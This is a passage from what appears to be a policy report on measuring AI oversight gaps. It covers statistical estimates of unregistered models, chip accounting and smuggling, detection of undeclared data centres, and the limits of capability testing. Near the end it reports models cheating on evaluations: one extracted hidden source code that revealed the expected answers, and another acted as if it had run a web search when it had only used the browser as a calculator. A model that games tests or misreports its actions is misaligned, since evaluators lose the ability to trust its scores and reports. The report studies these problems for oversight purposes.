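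| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

Of the 25 models in the cloud records, 20 are on the public list. The register has 16 of those 20 (80%) but only two of the other five (40%). The public list and the register therefore tend to include the same models, so the estimate of 36 was too low.

Statisticians allow for this with a *log-linear model*, which includes a term for the link between each pair of lists. It assumes that the link between two lists is equally strong among models on the third list and models not on it. The strength of the link is measured by an odds ratio, which is (16 × 3) ÷ (4 × 2) = 6 among models in the cloud records. If *x* is the number of models on no list, the odds ratio among models not in the cloud records is (4 × *x*) ÷ (6 × 2). Setting this equal to 6 gives *x* = 18 and a total of 55 models.

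This result is fragile because it rests on so few models. Two models are on the register and in the cloud records but not on the public list. If one of them turned out not to be in the cloud records, the estimate of missing models would rise from 18 to 54. The data also can't test the assumption that the link is equally strong in both groups, because that would require knowing how many models are on no list.

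Anne Chao, another statistician, derived a minimum that needs weaker assumptions. It uses *f1*, the number of models on exactly one list, and *f2*, the number on exactly two. If many models are on only one list and few are on two, there are probably many more on none. For *t* lists,

*missing models ≥ ((t − 1) ÷ t) × f1² ÷ (2 × f2)*

In the example, 11 models are on one list and ten are on two, so Chao's bound gives at least (2/3) × 11² ÷ (2 × 10), or about four, missing models and a total of at least 41. The bound holds even if some models are much easier to find than others, as long as the lists are about equally thorough and their compilers work independently. Copying reduces the number of models on only one list, which lowers the bound but leaves it a valid minimum. Wrong entries are more dangerous because a model that one compiler wrongly places above the threshold will usually be on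 that list alone, which raises the bound. A regulator could defend "at least 41" more easily than "about 55" if it had first checked the 11 single-list models.

Where only one list exists, *Counting the Uncounted* estimates the number of missing cases by using an outside expectation of the total and directly checking reports that the search had not flagged. A regulator could similarly check models that it believes are below the threshold. Suppose there are 200 such models, the regulator demands training records for 40 chosen at random, and two are above the threshold. That implies about ten among the 200, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from two to about 34. This check would directly address undisclosed compute, Epoch AI's main difficulty, but would still miss models that nobody had heard of.

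### What counts as one model

Two lists can be compared only if their compilers count the same things. Epoch AI counts training runs in its forecast of model numbers. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP likewise has one entry for Llama 3.1 405B and all its variants. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, the database normally includes the one that used the most compute. The EU also counts by pre-training run, so its register should be fairly easy to match with Epoch AI's list.

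Outsiders often can't tell which releases share a run, though, as with GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, but thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the three entries describe one run, and the count of 33 should be 31.

If compilers use different rules, a model can be on both lists without anyone noticing. For example, one compiler may list a training run under the name of its first release and another under the name of its latest. If this hides five of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimated total rises from 36 to 48, with the 12 extra models due entirely to the difference in names.

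Counting every release separately causes a different problem. Suppose ten of the famous models have four releases each, and both lists include every release. This adds 30 entries to each list and to the overlap, so the lists have 60 and 54 entries and share 50. The estimated number of missing entries falls from two to 0.8, and the register's coverage rises from 67% to 83%, although the regulator has found nothing new.

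Similar choices affect counts of developers. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, found 27 laboratories that trained and released a commercial video model between 2024 and late 2026. Other definitions, such as one that also included research previews, gave totals from 24 to 34.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, partly solves this problem with a separate category for a "variant", an event whose causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). A register of models could likewise have one entry for each training run and list the releases under it. The regulator could then count either runs or releases, and compare the register with other lists using whichever unit they use.

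### Uses of these methods on AI

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI models or AI incidents. Capture-recapture seems more promising for incidents, because several public databases already collect them, but those databases do not meet the method's conditions.

Incident databases draw on overlapping sources. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe the AI Incident Database as a manual collection of cases from the news and media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases generally rely on media coverage, and so miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Because the databases include the same widely reported failures and miss the same unreported ones, an estimate of the total number of incidents based on their overlap would probably be too low.

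The databases also count different things. Mengesha and colleagues compare the AI Incident Database with a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The two define incidents slightly differently, and the monitor also includes some reports of general patterns or potential vulnerabilities. The AI Incident Database sometimes combines related events under one title. Matching their entries would require many judgements, and each missed match would raise the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues think under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

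Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* describes a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact to supply the denominators that raw incident counts lack. That is a different task from estimating how many incidents the databases have missed.

Researchers have applied a related method to the output of individual models. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see, based on how many they have seen only once. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies it to the different meanings a language model gives when it answers the same question repeatedly. The basic formula is

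*coverage = 1 − (meanings seen once ÷ number of answers)*

If a model answers ten times and two of the meanings occur only once, estimated coverage is 80%, so there is about a 20% chance that the next answer will have a new meaning. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a paper on how many theorems language models know, draws on the same research, including a well-known estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew. Researchers can question a model as often as they like, but someone estimating the number of models has only a few lists, whose compilers have often read the same news.

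## Accounting for AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

A secret AI model may leave no public trace, but the chips that train it come from a handful of factories, and someone has to buy them. An inspector can start with the number of chips produced, subtract those with a known owner, and see how many of the rest are in a known building. The remainder is the most hardware anyone could be hiding. Satellite images, electricity records and informants can then help find any undeclared data centres.

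### From chips produced to chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, wanted to know which part of an international AI agreement would fail first. *How to Catch a GPU* uses data from Epoch AI to calculate how many advanced AI chips can be traced. By their account, manufacturers had produced 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed about 15% of all the chips.

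| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 | 100% |
| Named owner, catalogued data centre | about 3.0 | 15% |
| Named owner, building not in the catalogue | about 12.7 | 63% |
| China as a whole | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other and unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |

(The table assumes that every catalogued data centre has a named owner.)

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster a tenth that size could finish, in about three hours, a training run banned under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

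This bound treats a chip as accounted for once someone knows its owner, which is reasonable if the worry is an unknown buyer. Under a treaty, however, a government might cheat by using a well-known company's chips on its own territory. The other parties would then care about where chips are, and about 17 million chips had no known location.

Koopmanschap and Barten call their units chips, but Epoch AI's figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each type of chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number sold. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, lists about 112,000 Huawei chips at a site in Horinger,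 Inner Mongolia, with a combined capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.7 each. A missing million H100-equivalents could be about 430,000 of the Google chips or 1.4 million of Huawei's. Inspectors counting hardware in a building need the number of chips, but estimates of what a hidden cluster could train require H100-equivalents.

### Newer figures

The share of the world's AI computing capacity that Epoch AI has located at specific data centres has roughly tripled since Epoch AI first published it. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported in November 2025 that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered, which Epoch AI rounded to 15%. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 44% across 86 sites. The database's *Methodology* gives 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That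 interval implies that 21% to 70% of capacity was still missing from the database.

Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States. Coverage of China is weaker. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If cumulative computing power also grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If 22% of that still had no named owner, the unattributed amount would have risen from 4.5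 million to 11 million without any decline in the quality of the accounts.

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Under an agreement, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement took effect. With the growth assumed above, they would have about 20 million H100-equivalents to find if the agreement started at the beginning of 2026, and 50 million if it started a year later.

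### How reliable is the remainder?

A small percentage error in the total can produce a large percentage error in the remainder. If the true total were 22.2 million, 10% higher than Epoch AI's estimate, and the figures for the named companies' holdings were correct, the remainder would be 6.5 million instead of 4.5 million, or about 45% more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Errors for different chips may partly cancel in the total, but an error of 10% is plausible.

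Epoch AI also traces chips only in a loose sense, since it has no list of serial numbers. Its *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then divides that revenue among the customers using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the result using the customers' reported capital spending. A company's holding is therefore a share of an estimated total. If the named companies own 73% of the chips rather than 78%, another million H100-equivalents belong to someone else.

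Subtraction can reveal hidden chips only if the estimated total comes from evidence other than the known data centres, and some totals are based at least partly on those data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* puts the stock of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million, partly because the known data centres of one large project hold 1.3 million. A large unknown Trainium site would be missing from the catalogue and probably from the production total as well, so its chips would not show up in the remainder. Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's chips likewise comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres.

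The total also has gaps and timing problems. It covers the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), starts between 2022 and 2024 depending on the company, and includes chips that owners have since retired. Epoch AI thinks retirements have little effect because most of the stock is recent. Installation delays matter more. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running, assuming three months between sale and use. The other 4 million were probably in transit, in storage or being installed. An inspector who compared sales with operating data centres on a single day would find almost as many chips missing because of these delays as there were chips without a named owner.

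A government that required manufacturers to report every sale could count chips directly instead of estimating the number from revenue. Counting chips has already exposed a discrepancy at Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued Megaspeed's sites. Press reports suggest that some of the other 50,000 may have gone to China.

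### From alleged smuggling to total smuggling

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity had been smuggled there by the end of 2025. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its separate figure of 1.12 million for China, so most of them are probably among the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners in the accounts above.

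Epoch AI began by listing 12 alleged cases from indictments and investigative journalism. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents. One is Megaspeed, with about 111,000. The other concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

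These are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, but it also states that most of the servers in the case went there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro shipments, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the ten smaller cases, come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, which lowers the estimate to about 150,000.

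The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected:

*total smuggled = confirmed amount ÷ detection rate*

This is the CDC's formula for the sensitivity of disease surveillance, rearranged to give the total. At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25%, the total would be 150,000 divided by 0.25, or 600,000. Epoch AI ran many simulations with random values for each input and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

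Most of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, for which Epoch AI's 90% range is 10% to 80%. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

| Input | Range | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None to all | 430,000 to 780,000 |
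| Accuracy of the reports | 61% to 94% | 460,000 to 710,000 |

Varying the detection rate alone changes the total by a factor of eight, which covers nearly all of Epoch AI's interval. Each of the other two inputs changes it by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's report is inconsistent about the range of the detection rate, which a footnote gives as 10% to 60%. With 60% as the upper limit, the lowest total in the first row would be 250,000.

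For its figure of 25%, Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. No study of chip smuggling supports the figure. Epoch AI argues that tax evasion and corporate fraud are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud and catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out a detection rate of 15% or 50%, which would give totals of 1 million and 300,000.

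A single detection rate also works poorly when two cases dominate the list. Without the Supermicro case, the same calculation would give a total of about 270,000. The estimate would have more than doubled when prosecutors published the indictment, although the amount of smuggling had not changed. In principle, an analyst should raise the assumed detection rate after such a discovery, but nobody knows by how much.

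### The resale market as a second estimate

Epoch AI's second estimate starts with the market for banned chips inside China, where selling them is not illegal:

*total smuggled = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors*

In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. For that year, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. It took these ranges from an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The midpoints of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors, which brings the total number smuggled to about 146,000.

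The average vendor sells more than this midpoint implies, because a few very large sellers pull the average up. The *Financial Times* reported that one of them sold almost $400 million of chips in mid-2025. After allowing for larger vendors in those months, Epoch AI estimated a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggling through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

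The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 are close, given how uncertain both are. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the two estimates could easily have been wrong in the same way. Covering the same chips doesn't weaken it, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so two perfect estimates would cover exactly the same ones.

The two estimates are partly independent. Their main inputs differ, so a wrong detection rate would affect only the first estimate and a wrong count of vendors only the second. But the same analysts chose the assumptions for both, journalists supplied much of the evidence for both, and five of the 12 alleged cases are also on the resale list. A company that quietly arranged its own shipments would probably be missing from the evidence for both estimates, and Epoch AI can allow for such companies only through its assumed values of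 25% and 82%.

Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging simulated results from each, giving more weight to the first. This gave a median of 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is above that of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000) because a very low result from one simulation is usually averaged with a more ordinary result from the other. Averaging this way is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. If both estimates were always too high or too low together, averaging them would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly correlated, which would make the published interval somewhat too narrow.

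Comparisons with other work offer less support than they seem to. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. He started from the CNAS figures for 2024, which also shaped Epoch AI's resale estimate, so the three estimates are closely related. Much of the gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from different assumptions about chip types. Epoch AI's chip count is only 23% higher (466,000 against 378,000), but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher because it assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest models.

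Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy 140,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices implied by Epoch AI's alleged cases, about $15,000 to $23,000 each. Some of the gap may instead reflect ordinary servers or differences in how customs officials record shipments. The gap makes a very low total less likely, but it does little to rule out high totals because it covers only one route.

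Investigators at C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips. They counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and concluded that their findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, and more than half of the million or so H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. The upper end of its range, 1.6 million, exceeds that million. The comparison is loose, because most smuggled chips probably went to ordinary commercial users, and nothing suggests that they are all in one place. But it shows that Koopmanschap and Barten's bound depends on tracing chips that smugglers have tried to hide.

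### How detection depends on size

Chip accounting can show how much hardware is missing, but not where it is. Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then confirms them with satellite images and building permits. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Searching for one site can also reveal others, as when Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio.

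Satellite images also help analysts estimate how much hardware a site could hold. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the computers inside. It thinks these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

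Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how the visible signs change as a data centre gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

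The largest of these sites stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its floor area. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000, so a cooling tower alone would not identify a data centre. Analysts would also have to look at the type and arrangement of the towers.

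The best direct evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to judge whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that recognised half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. A perfect score on large sites also leaves some doubt. If there were 30 large sites, a classifier that misses 5% would still find all 30 about a fifth of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

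Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. Someone had already chosen the locations in Clymer's sample, whereas Epoch AI has to work out where to look. It warns that many sites below 100 MW, ten times the classifier's limit, may be missing from its catalogue. Scanning a whole country with the classifier would remove the need to choose where to look, but wrongly flagging even 1% of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

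More computing also fits into 10 MW as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents, or about 12,000 per 10 MW. A search that reliably finds only sites of 10 MW or more will therefore miss more computing as chips improve. A few sites above the limit are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, according to Epoch AI, but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

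Small data centres are also hard to find in electricity records. Data centres draw a lot of power steadily, day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Other steady users include cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137, and factories that run continuously. Inspectors could plausibly check a few thousand candidates one by one. But at 0.1 MW, there are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres among millions of commercial customers with similar demand.

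All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment would make detection harder at every size, and that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could then escape notice.

They conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of an agreement to fail if the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling. Inspectors can monitor known chips one at a time, even if a violation requires only a few. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, and more buildings could contain them.

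### Combining methods

Inspectors can use several methods at once. If one method has a probability *p1* of finding a site and another has a probability *p2*, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)*

Suppose satellite images would reveal 60% of undeclared sites and informants would reveal 50%. If the two methods are independent, together they would miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of sites and find 80%. A third independent method that finds 30% of sites would raise the total to 86%.

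The formula overstates the combined rate when two methods tend to miss the same sites. Suppose half of all undeclared sites are large and half are small, and that satellite images and electricity records each find 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each method finds 50% overall, so the formula gives a combined rate of 75%. Together, the two methods actually find 99% of the large sites but only 19% of the small ones, or 59% overall, so the second method adds nine percentage points rather than 25.

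Most of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss are worse at finding small sites, which produce less heat, use less power, employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Aerial images capture more detail than satellite images, but both show only the outside of a building. Inspectors can reduce the problem by applying the formula separately to each group of similarly sized sites. In the example, this gives the correct 99% and 19%, and shows which sites are more likely to be missed.

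Size may not be the only reason that different methods miss the same sites. A site in a closed military area could be hard to photograph from the air and also unlikely to produce informants. If nobody knows how far the blind spots overlap, the safest claim is that the combined detection rate is at least as high as that of the better method. If satellite images detect 60% of sites and informants reveal 50%, the combined rate could be anywhere from 60%, if informants reveal only sites that the images also show, to 100%, if they reveal every site that the images miss. Testing the second method on sites that the first had missed would give a better estimate. If informants reported only 20% of those, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%.

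Chip accounting is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on what a building looks like, at least when the production total comes from sales records. It also makes the search for buildings more effective. Suppose a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, and inspectors are confident that they would have found any site with more than 10,000. The missing chips must then be spread over at least 100 sites. If each site had only a 5% chance of discovery, and discoveries were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 99.4%.

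Accounting for total chip sales cannot reveal a single small undeclared site. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is 0.005% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, and no sales estimate is accurate enough to show that so few are missing. Manufacturers' records could reveal such a cluster only if they tracked almost every chip to its destination.

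## How much of a model's capabilities the tests cover

Once a regulator has found a model, someone still has to find out what it can do. Testers may not think to look for a capability, they may never get to the model, or they may use a test that is too easy or too poorly run to show how capable the model is. A capability that nobody looks for will not be detected, however good the tests for other capabilities are.

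### Capabilities nobody has listed

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks for signatories to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Developers' own lists are similar but often shorter. Nine of the 12 company safety policies compared in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cover two to four risk areas. Only Google DeepMind's covers all four areas in the Code (weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated AI research, which the paper counts as a form of loss of control). In the United States, the executive order described earlier has government testers focus on hacking alone.

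The comparison covers what companies promise, so some may test for more than their policies mention. It also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

Few companies explain which risks they leave out. Cohere does, saying that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because the research on them is immature. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, and both require that the risk be measurable. Excluding a risk as unmeasurable can be self-fulfilling, because a company has little reason to build a test for a risk that isn't on its list, and without a test the risk stays unmeasurable.

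All 12 policies scored 10% or less on having a process for finding risks outside their lists. Ziosi and colleagues describe several such processes from safety engineering. A team can go through a system part by part and ask what would happen if each quantity were missing, too high or too low. It can also start from a disaster and work backwards to possible causes. Engineers developed these methods for bounded, predictable systems, and a general-purpose model has no parts list. Published catalogues of AI risks help testers avoid blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues note that these catalogues can give a misleading sense of completeness. Incident databases can't reveal risks that haven't yet caused harm.

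Developers can automate part of the search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an existing model, after identifying details have been removed. An automated audit then looks through the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Applied to GPT-5.1 after its release, the audit found a behaviour that nobody had been tracking beforehand, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

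Calculator hacking is the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic from the releases they studied. The audit found this behaviour, which was fairly common, and they call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

The method also shows what models do when ordinary people use them, not what they could do. If hardly anyone asks a chatbot to design a pathogen, the conversations won't show whether it can. Finding an unlisted capability usually requires a new task, and models are still poor at inventing those. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked several models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

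### Models nobody has tested

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined how often the public record contains both a model's training compute and a comparable measure of its abilities. He used the 50% time horizon as the measure of ability, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

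Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its sample of 62 does not include every system. He chose systems partly because they had the records he needed, and he lists four others he knows he left out. His evidence goes up to 12 August 2026.

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR horizon | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| No METR horizon | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 43 | 19 | 62 |

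The gaps differ between closed and open-weight models. Of the 62 systems, 27 are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer or its partners. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of these 27, including every closed model in the sample from 2026, but METR has measured horizons for 26. The other 35 systems are open-weight models, which anyone can download. All 35 have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon.

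Only seven systems have both figures, so the sample is of little use for checking whether a compute threshold identifies the most capable models. The seven are also clustered in a period when developers still disclosed enough to estimate compute, so a trend fitted to them might not hold for the models of 2026.

A model without a METR horizon may still have been tested. Costa cites a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and companies may have private results. METR's aims partly explain the pattern. When METR (2026) updated its measurements in January, it left out some models because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. Leaving them out is reasonable for tracking a trend, but not for a regime that aims at coverage, because dangerous capabilities spread to models behind the frontier.

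Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six appeared in peer-reviewed publications. By a standard index of concentration, the 71 results are about as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally productive sources. METR's 52 results share tasks and methods, so if its tasks suit one kind of model, all 52 are biased the same way. Costa does not blame METR for this, but he wants more programmes to measure the same models independently.

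### Tests too easy or too weakly run

METR first times people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve to the results, relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)*

where *s* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *s* is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the model succeeds at 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

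In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. METR therefore reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours" and considers measurements above that unreliable.

Five tasks are too few to measure a model's horizon precisely. Suppose all five take 16 hours and a model completes every one. Its true success rate on such tasks could be 99%, but a model with a rate of 55% would also complete all five about one time in 20. On the curve above, a rate of 55% means a horizon of about 20 hours, and 99% means one of about 1,600 hours, most of a working year. A regulator with only this test could not tell which of these horizons the model had.

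METR has since raised the upper limit of what its task suite can measure. It published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite.

Changing the test suite also changes the scale on which horizons are measured. Costa compared seven models that METR measured both before and after its January update. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6. He calculates that detecting a distortion of 10% would take about 31 models measured on both suites. A rule for models with a horizon above, say, 40 hours would have to specify the version of the suite.

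Some models cheat on tests, which makes their scores ambiguous. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 20. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if testers discard those 20 tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 80% figure overstates the model's skill at the intended tasks, and the 60% figure leaves out the skill it needed to cheat.

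A model's score also depends on the software testers run it in. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, when testers ran it in the benchmark's neutral software, and 99.9% in software adapted to OpenAI's model. An evaluator who used only the neutral software would have seriously underestimated what the model could do with better support.

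Safety filters can have a similar effect. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of long professional tasks on which the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Models have plenty of room to improve on the test, but their scores depend on what their filters allow as well as on what they can do. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, the test's makers think filters held back both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra moves into first place if you leave out three affected fields, including biology and cybersecurity. A filtered model that scores low in biology may still have the knowledge, and someone could later find a way around the filter. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which should help to separate the model's ability from the effect of its filters.

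GDPx also has the opposite problem to METR's ceiling. Every model scored zero on its legal tasks, so those tasks can't distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is nowhere near.

Limited time also narrows what testers can examine. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. It looked only at how the model might affect AI research and described the evaluation as preliminary.

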